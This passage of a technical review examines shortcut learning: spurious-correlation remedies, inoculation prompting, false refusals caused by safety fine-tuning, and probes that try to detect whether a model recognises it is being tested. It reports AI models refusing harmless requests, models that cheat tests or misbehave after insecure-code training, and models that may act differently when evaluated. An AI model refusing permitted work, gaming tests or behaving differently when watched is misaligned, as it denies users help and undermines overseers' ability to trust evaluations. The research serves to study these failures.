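IRM handled all three origins, although its gains ranged from 7 to 58 points. On data with the same links as in training, it scored 2 to 12 points below ordinary training. It generally did better when the environments differed more. If the shortcut is equally strong in every environment, IRM cannot detect it and behaves like ordinary training.

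The method also worked on a naturally occurring shortcut, the link between gender and profession in biographies. Over ten pairs of professions, it raised average accuracy from 43% to 79% on a test that reversed the link. It was less successful when Grunenwald and colleagues added actors' names to film reviews, usually Morgan Freeman in positive ones and Adam Sandler in negative ones. When the name was misleading, IRM with a strong penalty scored 67.1%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. But on reviews without added names, IRM scored 71.6%, compared with 75.9% for ordinary training.

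Tan and colleagues found much less benefit from IRM. It averaged 0.59 in their tests, compared with 0.57 for ordinary training and 0.65 for subsampling. This may be because they used the text sources as environments, and the share of positive labels differed greatly between sources. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the label proportions equal across environments, which they say IRM needs when the label influences the text. They also trained only one layer, whereas a fully trained model might satisfy the penalty by memorising texts. They did not compare IRM with balancing on the same data, so it remains unclear whether IRM would outperform subsampling even in favourable conditions.

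## Remedies when topics are unlabelled or the data cannot be rebalanced

To balance a collection, developers have to name the confound, record it for each text as a group label, and have enough texts in every combination of label and topic. Often they can't do all three. Recent methods try to work without a named confound, without group labels, or without any texts that break the usual link between topic and label.

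### Finding a shortcut that nobody has named

The topic floor estimates how much accuracy unlabelled topics could explain, but it doesn't show whether a model relies on any of them. *UNMASK*, which Ravuru and Srivastava released in August 2026, is a program that looks for specific shortcuts and then tests whether a trained classifier uses them. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training texts in small batches, without their labels, and suggests superficial patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for "never", "no" or "not".
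2. The program runs each check on the texts and keeps patterns that are linked to a label. The link must also hold in the 30% of texts that the program sets aside.
3. It then looks at the exceptions, the texts that have the pattern but not the usual label. If the classifier gives them the usual label more often than it does texts without the pattern, the pattern goes on to the last step.
4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and a second language model checks the label. The program concludes that the classifier relies on the pattern if its probability for the usual label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

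The last step distinguishes correlations that the model uses from those that are only present in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to the sentence pairs of MultiNLI (MNLI), CivilComments, and two collections of film reviews.

| Training data and model | Correlations tested | Model relied on them | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, BERT | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 10 | 6 | 4 |
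| Film reviews (SST-2), BERT | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Film reviews (IMDB), BERT | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| CivilComments, BERT | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| CivilComments, RoBERTa | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A model may rely on a pattern even if a test doesn't confirm it. The strongest correlation in MNLI was a word like "always" in the first sentence with a word like "never" in the second, which multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten. The test did not confirm that either model relied on this pattern, and Ravuru and Srivastava cite this as evidence that models can ignore a strong correlation. But they had only 27 edited texts for it, and the average effect was about 7 points, roughly the same as for two patterns they did confirm in BERT. A larger test might have confirmed this one too.

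In the film reviews, the patterns were lists of words such as "excellent" and "terrible". Removing them changed the classifier's probabilities by less than 1 point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words are part of the sentiment the model is meant to detect. However, an edit that keeps a review positive has to leave or add other signs of praise, so the probabilities could barely change even if the classifier uses the listed words. The test could miss a topical shortcut for the same reason, because many words in a text indicate its topic and removing a few leaves it easy to recognise.

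The CivilComments results are the closest to a topic shortcut. Six of the ten patterns were lists of words for religious, racial or other groups, and together they covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had labelled. Removing these patterns lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 percentage points. Some of that drop may come from other patterns, because the edits removed every listed pattern in a comment at once, including insults such as "idiot", which are arguably evidence of toxicity rather than a shortcut. When the researchers targeted one pattern at a time, nine of the ten still affected BERT.

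The lines of code can then sort the training texts into groups without human labels. Retraining BERT's last layer on groups balanced this way raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% worst-group accuracy with hand-labelled groups. Groups based on the ten single words most closely tied to a label gave only 64.8%, because those words were all insults and none named a demographic group.

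Last-layer retraining did not help on MNLI. The best method there trained BERT together with a small model that received only the shortcuts as input, so that training pushed BERT less toward learning them. It raised accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test designed to make models fail if they rely on word overlap between two sentences.

Ravuru and Srivastava's program can detect some topic bias, although they say it can't, because no exact rule can define a topic. A list of religious words is a rough topic detector, and in a benchmark of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, the program also found that answers naming a Harry Potter house were more likely to be preferred. It is more likely to miss topics without a small set of characteristic words.

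### Choosing examples without group labels

Developers may suspect a shortcut without knowing which examples follow it. They could look for examples that are difficult for a partly trained model, using the difficulty scores that many methods for shrinking datasets already compute. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, argue that these scores mostly reflect whether an example follows the shortcut. For example, an odd-looking water bird photographed on water is scored as easy, while a typical one on land is scored as hard.

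They support this with a proof about the start of training. Let β_c be the strength of the target signal, β_s the strength of the shortcut, and α the share of examples for which the shortcut gives the right label. The model's score for the right label initially changes in proportion to

β_c + β_s(2α − 1) where the shortcut is right, and

β_c − β_s(2α − 1) where it is wrong.

If β_s(2α − 1) is larger than β_c, the model at first gets worse on every exception. In the thousand-text example, α is 0.9, so this happens when topic is more than 1.25 times as strong as style. The proof assumes that the network is extremely wide and processes the two features separately, and that each feature has the same strength in every example. If the strengths vary, the model can improve from the start on exceptions with a strong target signal.

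To separate the two kinds of difficulty, Fazla and Hashemi train two models. They train the first for a tenth of the usual time and exaggerate its reliance on the shortcut by reweighting the examples after each pass through the data. Each example's weight is exp(−loss / median loss), where the loss measures how wrong the model is on that example. An example with no loss has a weight of 1, one with the median loss has a weight of 0.37, and one with three times the median loss has a weight of 0.05.

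They then freeze this model and train a second one, adding the logarithm of the first model's probabilities to the second model's scores. In the thousand-text example, if the first model has learned topic, it already contributes 2.20 in favour of "formal" for a text on politics. The best predictor adds or subtracts 1.39 for style, so the second model has only style left to learn.

Each example's average loss under the first model measures how badly the shortcut fits it, and its average loss under the second measures how hard its target signal is. Fazla and Hashemi use the first model's losses to find the likely exceptions and select as many as fit in the subset. They fill any remaining places with other examples, chosen by their losses under the second model. They usually take these from the whole range of difficulty for small subsets, but they take the easiest for large ones.

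If this worked perfectly on the thousand texts, a subset of 200 would contain all 100 exceptions and 100 other texts. Subsampling produces essentially the same balance when the groups are known.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The column for a common difficulty score shows the result of training on the hardest 10% of examples.

| Dataset | All data | Random 10% | Hardest 10%, common score | 10% chosen with group labels | 10% chosen by two-stage scores |
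|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2 | 62.2 | 88.1 | 92.7 | 91.9 |
| Coloured digits | 56.6 | 1.8 | 52.7 | 71.7 | 83.4 |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 73.2 | 66.0 | 35.2 | 70.1 | 79.4 |
| Cars, urban or rural backgrounds | 66.0 | 51.1 | 28.5 | 84.0 | 84.3 |

Training on 10% of the data beat training on all of it by 6 to 27 points in worst-group accuracy. The improvement comes from better balance, not from the small size. Waterbirds has 240 exceptions among 4,795 training images, so a subset of about 480 can be half exceptions. With 80% of the data, worst-group accuracy fell to between 62% and 84%. However, using the 10% subset lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.0% to 92.8%.

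Using the small subset doesn't reduce computation the first time, because scoring takes about 1.1 times as much computation as ordinary training on the full dataset, and the final model then trains for as many steps as it would on all the data. Developers save effort only if they reuse the subset. Training other network designs on it improved on ordinary training by 4 to 28 points.

Fazla and Hashemi used no group labels for training or tuning. They copied most settings from earlier studies but chose a different selection rule for the digits. Varying two of the method's own settings changed worst-group accuracy by less than 3 points. But a developer with a new collection would have no earlier settings to copy, and Idrissi and colleagues found that choosing settings by average accuracy made balancing much less effective.

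All four datasets contain images, so the method's value for text is unknown. The method depends on the model learning the shortcut before the target signal. That is plausible for topic, but the GPT-3 models that Si and colleagues tested relied more on sentiment than on topic. Mislabelled texts would also have a high loss under the first model, so the method could fill a small subset with errors.

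### Stating the false rule during training

If every text on a topic has the same label, there are no exceptions to select or reweight. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) instead left the false link in their restaurant review data and told the model about it during training.

In one experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained to rate the sentiment of reviews from 0 to 4. Each prompt contained a review and tags for the aspects it mentioned, such as food or service. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had a score of 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this link, so a model that relied on mentions of ambiance would do badly.

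The researchers added a sentence to each training prompt, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." They left it out when testing. They tried six versions of the sentence and compared them with:

- the original model without further training
- ordinary training on the same reviews
- ordinary training on reviews without the false link
- ordinary training followed by a test prompt saying that any category can have any score
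- training with a false statement about an irrelevant category, such as food or shoe size.

They averaged the results over at least ten training runs. The best sentence recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false link, and even the worst did substantially better than the warning in the test prompt, which had little effect by itself. The irrelevant statements worked much less well than the accurate ones, so the benefit didn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing. The method also beat the alternatives when the researchers made the link less obvious by tying high scores to food and removing the tags.

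Wichers and colleagues suggest that the sentence works because it makes the model show the unwanted behaviour before training starts. The training data then give it less reason to change. In their simplified account, the change that remains once the sentence is gone is

change = k × (T* − T_prompt)

where T* is the amount of the behaviour that the training data call for, T_prompt is the amount that the untrained model shows when given the sentence, and k is the share of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts.

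For example, suppose the behaviour is rating reviews higher when they mention ambiance, and fitting the training data requires a gap of 2.5 points. If the untrained model shows no gap, ordinary training adds the full 2.5 points. If the sentence already produces a gap of 2 points and k is 0.8, training adds only 0.8 × (2.5 − 2) = 0.4 points to the gap on ordinary prompts.

If this account is right, sentences that produce more of the behaviour before training should protect better against it. The correlation between the two was 0.90 in the restaurant experiment and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three others, on flattery, toxic replies and code that cheats its tests. Developers could therefore compare sentences before training. However, the researchers measured reliance on ambiance partly with reviews that reversed the link, and a developer whose data contain no such reviews would have to collect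 or write some.

Asking for one behaviour during training can also stop a model from learning another that developers want. When Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on replies that were both playful and empathetic, asking for playful replies during training stopped the model from learning empathy as well as playfulness. They think this happened because playful replies tend to be empathetic. A sentence about topic could likewise interfere with learning the target signal if it also prompts the model to show that signal.

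### Later results with inoculation prompts

Other experiments also suggest that an accurate description matters. In a concurrent paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code, which can make them misbehave in unrelated conversations. Prompts that described the misbehaviour in general terms or specifically mentioned insecure code reduced this effect, but an irrelevant prompt did not.

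The method has trouble when a prompt can't produce the unwanted behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often failed to make models give bad medical advice, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. Asking a model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" produced more general misbehaviour, but some traits remained hard to produce with any prompt. Topical rules are less likely to have this problem, since a model has little reason to refuse to rate ambiance reviews more highly.

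A more relevant concern is that the model may keep the false rule and apply it only in some contexts. When Wichers and colleagues told the trained restaurant model to rate ambiance reviews more highly, it relied on ambiance more than a model trained without the sentence. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that, in Qwen2.5 models of two sizes, suppressed behaviour returned more strongly when a prompt produced internal activations like those from the inoculated training prompts. Similar activations predicted its return better than similar wording did, so checking prompts for the original sentence may not be enough. The evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours.

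### What developers need to know in advance

| Method | Knowledge of the shortcut | Exceptions in the training data | Tested on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UNMASK* | None, but the task description must make clear what is irrelevant | Needed | Yes |
| Fazla and Hashemi | Only that models learn it before the target signal | Needed | No |
| Wichers and colleagues | An accurate description in words | Not needed | Yes |

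A developer could use *UNMASK* to find a shortcut and then describe it in an inoculation prompt, but this would fail on the restaurant reviews. By default, the program discards any pattern found in more than 90% of the texts with a given label, because such a pattern may be part of what the label means. Ambiance appears in all the high-scoring reviews, so the filter would remove it. Developers can turn the filter off, but the program would still have no exceptions to examine in its third step. A topic-only baseline would expose the link between ambiance and high scores more easily, because a classifier given only the tags could separate high scores from low ones perfectly.

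## Refusal training: refusing a subject instead of a harmful request

Chatbot developers want a model to refuse requests for harmful help, such as instructions for a burglary, and to answer everything else. They commonly teach this through *safety fine-tuning*, which is further training on harmful requests paired with refusals. The target signal is whether a request is harmful. But a harmful request also has a subject, a setting and phrasing, which may be innocent. If these appear in the training data only with refusals, the model can learn to refuse harmless requests that share them. Researchers call it a *false refusal* when a model refuses a request it should answer.

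Developers usually add harmless requests with helpful answers. Training then minimises

α × (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests)

where α sets how much the refusals count. At α = 1, the model trains on refusals alone.

### What remains when the harm is gone

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested whether models learn to refuse the innocent parts of harmful requests. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each request in a safety dataset and keep the rest. For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office became a request for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents "legally and securely". The researchers kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o answered it.

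GPT-4o also reworded each remainder in three increasingly loose ways. The loosest version of the cabinet request asked only how to obtain documents safely in an office. The researchers then fine-tuned two models on the original harmful requests. One was a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything, and the other was a Llama 2 chatbot that already had some safety training. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests each model refused.

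| Harmless request | Llama 3: before | Refusals alone | With harmless data | Llama 2: before | Refusals alone | With harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 3.6 | 100 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 94.7 | 66.9 |
| Paraphrased | 3.2 | 100 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 94.4 | 66.1 |
| One element dropped | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 92.0 | 62.3 |
| Several elements dropped | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 61.9 | 31.7 |

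The 100% refusal rate is hard to interpret because a model trained only on refusals may refuse any request, and this test included no unrelated requests for comparison. The columns with harmless data are more useful because there the model was also trained to answer. It still refused most of the remainders, but it refused fewer as the wording moved away from the training requests.

Part of that decline occurs because the looser versions also sound more innocent, and Llama 2 refused fewer of them even before fine-tuning. But similarity to the harmful requests also has its own effect, since fine-tuning increased refusals less for the looser versions. The increase fell from 45 points for the remainders to 29 for the loosest versions in Llama 2, and from 68 to 43 in Llama 3.

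In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of how refusal spreads. When a model trains on refusing a prompt x, the chance that it refuses another prompt x′ changes roughly in proportion to K(x′, x), which measures how much the model's outputs on the two prompts depend on the same weights. They calculated K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless ones that look harmful, and 25 ordinary ones. K between the harmful prompts and their look-alikes was high throughout safety fine-tuning, so refusals of the two kinds rose together. Some refusal also spread to ordinary prompts. Partway through training, a small model had about a 10% probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms.

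### 22,000 generic examples against 248 matched ones

If a filing cabinet appears in one harmful training request and nowhere else in the data, the words "filing cabinet" predict refusal perfectly. Adding thousands of harmless requests about recipes and holidays doesn't change that, but after adding one harmless request about a filing cabinet, the words no longer predict refusal. Comparison posts from one conversation did the same for the authorship models by keeping topic from predicting the author.

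Xue and colleagues applied it by training on the harmless remainders, each paired with a helpful answer. They compared these 248 examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The figures below are percentages for the Llama 3 model.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Refusals plus 22,000 generic examples | Refusals plus 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
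| General requests (Koala), refused | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| School mathematics, refused | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Database queries, refused | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Harmless requests that look harmful (OR-Bench), refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful requests (SORRY-Bench), complied with | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The matched examples prevented many false refusals, but they also made the model somewhat more likely to comply with harmful requests. Xue and colleagues state that their method brought refusals below the level before fine-tuning, but their table shows that this model refused more often than before on every harmless test, and more than three times as often on OR-Bench. All these figures come from searching replies for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which misses refusals worded differently and counts some evasive replies as compliance.

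The improvement seems to come from the matching, not merely from choosing a smaller dataset. When the researchers built the harmless examples from remainders with one element dropped, refusals on Koala rose back to 54.6%. With the loosest versions, they reached 60.3%. It is surprising that such a small rewording removed nearly all the benefit, since the model had refused the two kinds of remainder at similar rates. The experiment would be worth repeating with other random seeds.

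The refusals of school mathematics are harder to explain. A word problem about buying apples shares no subject with a burglary, so topic can't be the whole cause. Xue and colleagues suggest that matched examples help with database queries because "drop" and "inject" are alarming words in one setting and routine in the other, but arithmetic has no such vocabulary. Another possibility is that harmful requests differ from Alpaca's in many ways, including length and phrasing, so the model could learn to answer only requests that resemble Alpaca's and refuse the rest. The detector of machine-written text that flagged most human writing from unfamiliar sources may have failed for a similar reason. Matched examples would leave far fewer such differences to learn.

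The results also depend on the training method. Xue and colleagues also trained the Llama 3 model by reinforcement learning, which rewards acceptable replies instead of giving the model refusals to copy. With the generic examples, the model refused no mathematics problems but still refused 98.5% of the OR-Bench requests. Matched examples lowered that to 57.1%, but compliance with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench rose from 8.2% to 25.3%, a much larger increase than in the first experiment.

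Generic examples don't always do so badly. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned another version of Llama 3 on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals, and it refused 41% of the OR-Bench requests rather than nearly all of them. The two experiments started from different models and probably gave refusals different weight. The generic examples in Xue and colleagues' experiment may therefore be an unusually weak baseline for their method.

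Lu and colleagues also tried adding 250 harmless look-alikes that were not matched to the harmful training requests. Compliance on OR-Bench rose from 34% to 53% in one model, stayed at 59% in a second, and fell from 72% to 69% in a third. Compliance reached 71%, 85% and 83% when the researchers instead used the same 250 prompts in a separate stage before refusal training, to train each model to represent harmful requests and look-alikes differently. The two larger models handled harmful requests about as safely as before, though scores on some knowledge tests fell.

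### Reusing the words that trigger refusal

Developers can also target individual words instead of rewriting whole requests. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) masked each word of a harmful request in turn and measured how much the probability of refusal changed. They then had GPT-4o write harmless requests that contained the most influential words, for example by turning a request for an attack into a question about defending a system. They added these requests to the training data with helpful answers.

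In a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rate of false refusals on three test sets fell from 48.7% to 28.0% with supervised training and from 74.3% to 28.7% with reinforcement learning. The share of harmful requests that the model handled safely also fell, from 90.2% to 85.9% with supervised training and from 99.9% to 98.4% with reinforcement learning.

Choosing the words at random gave 35.3% in the supervised case, which is almost two thirds of the improvement. Randomly chosen words still tie the new request to the old one's subject, so the shared subject may explain much of the improvement. Choosing the words carefully helped mainly with harmful requests, only 80.2% of which the model handled safely when the words were random.

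### Two requests about the same election

Sometimes a developer wants a model to refuse only part of a subject. A chatbot for civics lessons should explain a refugee policy but perhaps not write propaganda about it. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, using about 40,000 such requests and refusals that the model itself wrote when instructed to. On the first attempt, the model failed to write a usable refusal for 20% of the requests. Dropping these would have left the hardest requests out of the training data, so the researchers retried with stronger instructions until only 0.2% still lacked a usable refusal.

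Training on these refusals alone raised the refusal rate on new manipulative requests from 9.5% to 84.8%. It also raised the refusal rate on the 250 safe prompts of XSTest from 2% to 74%. These are harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. Few of them are about politics, so a model that had learned to refuse only political requests would have answered most of them. The model probably learned a general readiness to refuse, because the training data contained no answers that would have favoured a narrower rule.

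To teach a model to refuse only the harmful requests on a subject, López-Ávila and colleagues generated pairs of requests, one harmless and one harmful, on the same subject. In a pair about the Australian Border Force and the country's refugee policy in 2020, the harmless request asked what role the force had played, and the harmful one asked the model to argue that its enforcement was malicious and deserved condemnation. Many people would consider that ordinary political argument, and the researchers acknowledge that it is up to whoever deploys the model to decide where to draw the line.

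They added 4,986 harmless requests from such pairs to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs.

| Refused (%) | Without the pair data | With the pair data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless member of the pair | 32.9 | 4.2 |
| Harmful member of the pair | 91.9 | 87.7 |

The model made 443 fewer false refusals and 64 fewer correct ones. If it had simply become more willing to answer every request, cutting false refusals to 4.2% would have lowered correct refusals much further, to about 54%, assuming its tendency to refuse had the same bell-shaped spread for harmful and harmless requests. The pair data evidently improved the model's ability to tell the two apart.

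López-Ávila and colleagues caution that the datasets they compared were not perfectly matched, partly because adding the pair data also increased the total amount of harmless training data. But quantity alone probably doesn't explain the result. In another comparison, Qwen3-8B still refused 53.0% of the harmless pair members after training on a mix that included 5,000 general harmless examples. Adding 5,000 harmless examples from pairs reduced this to 4.6%. In a second model, the rate fell from 82.0% to 28.7%. Rightful refusals also dropped by 3 to 4 points in both models. This is close to the variation between runs with different random seeds, but the drop recurred each time.

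A more serious doubt is that the model may have learned to rely on the form of a request instead of its topic. In both example pairs that the researchers print, the harmless request is a question and the harmful one is an instruction to argue for something. If most pairs follow this pattern, a model can do well by answering questions and refusing commands. The test pairs would not reveal this shortcut because they came from the same generator. Testing the model on harmless commands, such as a request to write a neutral summary of the refugee policy, would reveal it. The generated requests also have factual problems. For example, one harmless question is about the consequences of a 2019 military coup in Pakistan, which never took place.

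The benefit of the pairs was also limited to their subject. In the comparison with the 5,000 general examples, false refusals on XSTest stayed at 13.2% for Qwen3-8B and went from 18.0% to 19.2% for the other model. Breaking the link between politics and refusal does not help a model answer a question about killing a computer process. That requires harmless examples of the relevant kind. López-Ávila and colleagues built almost 12,000 of them, covering 18 kinds of harmless language that sounds alarming, such as figures of speech and legal terms. These examples reduced false refusals on XSTest, as one would expect if the problem there was a lack of such examples.

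### How many subjects need examples

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these datasets, with 16,000 harmless requests that look harmful, in 44 categories. The researchers extracted people, places, objects and ideas from harmful requests. One language model then wrote harmless requests around these, while another tried to judge whether they were safe. The researchers kept a request only if at least one model from a pool refused it.

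Zhang and colleagues tested 29 models. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the leading models at the time, complied with fewer than half of the requests, while DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5%. Size did not reliably predict compliance, since a Llama model with 1 billion parameters complied more often (78.4%) than one with 405 billion (56.3%). Because the dataset keeps only requests that some model had refused, these rates are a poor measure of how often the models refused ordinary users, but they show that the problem extended across many subjects and developers.

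The researchers then fine-tuned smaller models on 12,000 general examples and 1,300 from FalseReject. Compared with training on general examples alone, this raised the share of useful replies from Llama 3 8B on FalseReject's own test from 57.4% to 98.8%. On OR-Bench, whose requests were generated differently, the share rose from 44.6% to 64.7%. Although the FalseReject training data covered 44 categories, the improvement carried over only partly to harmless requests from another source.

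Scores on harmful requests stayed the same or improved slightly, but Zhang and colleagues' scoring method makes this less reassuring. Their training answers typically distinguish a safe reading of the request from an unsafe one, help with the safe reading and warn about the unsafe one. The scoring method counts such a partial answer as correct for both harmless and harmful requests, so a model that answered everything this way could score 100% on both without being able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

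### The wording of the refusal

All the remedies so far change the requests in the training data. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) keeps the same requests and changes the replies. A typical refusal in a safety dataset opens with a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", then gives reasons. Kim and Kim fine-tuned models on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests, and varied which parts of the refusals they kept. A model trained on the reasons alone still declines to help. For example, when asked how to blow up a house, it replies that doing so is illegal and dangerous.

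The next table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B in per cent. XSTest and OKTest contain harmless requests that look harmful, so higher scores are better on both. The last column shows the higher of the model's compliance rates on two sets of harmful requests.

| Form of the refusals in training | XSTest, answered | OKTest, answered | Harmful requests, complied with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement and reasons | 39 | 41 | 2 |
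| Stock statement only | 48 | 44 | 3 |
| "Thank you for asking!" and reasons | 44 | 46 | 4 |
| One of 15 varied statements and reasons | 55 | 55 | 2 |
| Reasons only | 71 | 60 | 6 |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80 | 72 | 5 |

The harmful requests and their subjects were the same in every row, yet the share of XSTest questions that the model answered doubled between the first row and the last. The phrase "Thank you for asking!" has nothing to do with refusing, but it did nearly as much damage as the stock statement, presumably because it was also a fixed opening that appeared only in replies to harmful requests. A model can produce a fixed opening in response to any cue that harmful requests share, but it has to use more of a request's content to write reasons that fit.

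Kim and Kim looked for this difference by removing one word at a time from a request and measuring how the model's uncertainty about the first word of its reply changed. They inspected 79 XSTest questions by hand. In the model trained on reasons alone, the influential words carried the real meaning of the question in 78 cases. In the model trained on stock statements and reasons, they did so in only 7, and in 48 the influential word was a risky one.

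A further experiment suggests that this is compatible with the idea that subject matter becomes a cue for refusal. Kim and Kim chose five risky words (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot) and trained five models on the same 256 harmful requests. In each model's data, they included the stock statement only in replies to the roughly 51 requests containing one of the words, and gave only reasons in the other replies. They then tested every model on 50 harmless questions for each word.

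Each model answered fewer of the questions containing its own word than the other four models did. The "shoot" model answered 72% of the harmless questions about shooting, while the others answered 88% to 90%. The difference averaged 11 percentage points across the five words, or between five and six questions out of 50. The effect and the samples were small, but the direction was the same for every word. The stock statement made the model more likely to refuse questions containing whichever word it accompanied, so a false refusal of this kind needs both a cue in the request and a reply that the model can easily learn to associate with that cue.

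Neither cause explains everything. With reasons alone, the model still failed to answer 29% of the XSTest questions, so removing the stock statement does not remove the link between risky words and refusal. In experiments by Xue and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, models trained by reinforcement learning had no fixed refusals to copy, yet they refused harmless look-alikes very often. Stock wording may better explain why refusal spreads to subjects unrelated to harm. In the experiments by Xue and colleagues, the Llama 3 model refused school mathematics when it was trained to copy written refusals but not when it was trained by reinforcement learning, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

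In a related experiment, López-Ávila and colleagues changed the helpful answers used in training. For about 5,000 general harmless requests, they replaced answers from an outside dataset with ones that Qwen3-8B had written itself and a second model had checked. False refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, although the requests stayed almost the same. The answers a model is trained on can therefore affect false refusals even when the subjects don't change.

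Developers could use both matched requests and better-written refusals, since they change different parts of the training data. None of these studies tested all four combinations of training with or without matched examples and with or without stock statements. That experiment would show whether matched examples still help once the stock statements are removed, and whether using both remedies lets through more harmful requests than using either alone.

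## Probes on language models: does the detector read the concept or the kind of text?

A probe is a classifier trained on a model's internal activations for labelled texts. Unlike refusal training, it leaves the model unchanged. The Bible experiment used a probe to measure how much content a classifier had kept. Developers also use probes to monitor chatbots, for example to detect harmful replies or lies. This takes almost no extra computation, because the chatbot computes the activations anyway. But a probe can learn a shortcut, like any other classifier trained on labelled texts.

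### How a probe picks up a shortcut

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. A standard probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here a₁, a₂, … are the activations, and σ does the conversion. Developers run labelled texts through the model, save the activations, and adjust only the weights w₁, w₂, … and the constant b.

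A capable model may well represent the concept the developers want to detect, but it also represents a text's language, layout, tone and subject. Only the labels in the probe's training data indicate which of these matters. If two properties always occur together in the training texts, the labels can't separate them, even if the model represents them separately.

In an invented example, a probe takes a weighted sum of two activations and classifies a text as a test of the model if the sum is positive. The first activation is +3 for multiple-choice questions and −3 for chat, and the second is +1 for tests and −1 for ordinary use. If every test in the training data is multiple choice and all ordinary use is chat, weights of 3 and 1 give the widest margin between the classes. A multiple-choice test then scores 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. An ordinary request laid out as a multiple-choice question scores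 3 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 8, so the probe classifies it as a test too. If the training data contain all four combinations, weights of 0 and 1 give the widest margin, and the layout no longer affects the score.

### A test detector that responded to layout

Safety testers worry that a model may behave better when it can tell that someone is testing it. Several groups have trained probes to detect whether a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, typically using benchmark questions for the tests and chats for ordinary use. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) checked whether such probes respond to the test or to its layout.

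Devbunova trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,076 benchmark questions and 1,076 chat requests of similar length. The layer has more activations than there are texts, so a linear probe could fit almost any labels perfectly, and a high training score would mean little. The informative scores come from two further sets that break the link between layout and purpose. Devbunova also trained a second probe on all four sets. The last two columns show the percentage of texts that each probe labelled as tests.

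| Texts | Meant as | Source | Probe trained on benchmarks and chat | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Casual test prompts | Test | Opening lines of dialogues in MuTual | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Chat requests | Ordinary use | ShareGPT | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | ShareGPT, rewritten by DeepSeek-V3 | 94.5 | 7.2 |

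The first probe labelled none of the chat requests as tests, but it labelled 94.5% of those that DeepSeek-V3 had turned into benchmark questions as tests. When DeepSeek-V3 made the requests sound academic without changing their layout, the probe still labelled almost none of them as tests, so the rewriter's own style doesn't explain the jump. This is strong evidence that the first probe had learned the layout of a benchmark question.

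### What the crossed data leaves open

Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the real difference between tests and ordinary use, because its error on the rewritten requests was only 7.2%. The data don't establish that, because each of the four sets has its own source and the tests never share one with the ordinary requests. The probe could have learned to distinguish MMLU, ARC, GSM8K and MuTual from anything derived from ShareGPT. The held-out texts came from the same sources, so testing on them couldn't reveal this.

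The perfect score on the casual tests strengthens the doubt. MuTual tests whether a model can follow a dialogue, but Devbunova used only the first line of each dialogue, which tests nothing by itself. A probe that labels every one of these lines as a test has probably learned what MuTual's opening lines look like, including that they are shorter than the other texts.

Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test safety. Neither probe labelled any of the prompts as a test. This is the expected result if the probes had learned only to recognise the sources in their training data, which did not include these collections. However, the prompts resemble what a malicious user might type, so even a probe that had learned the right concept might miss them.

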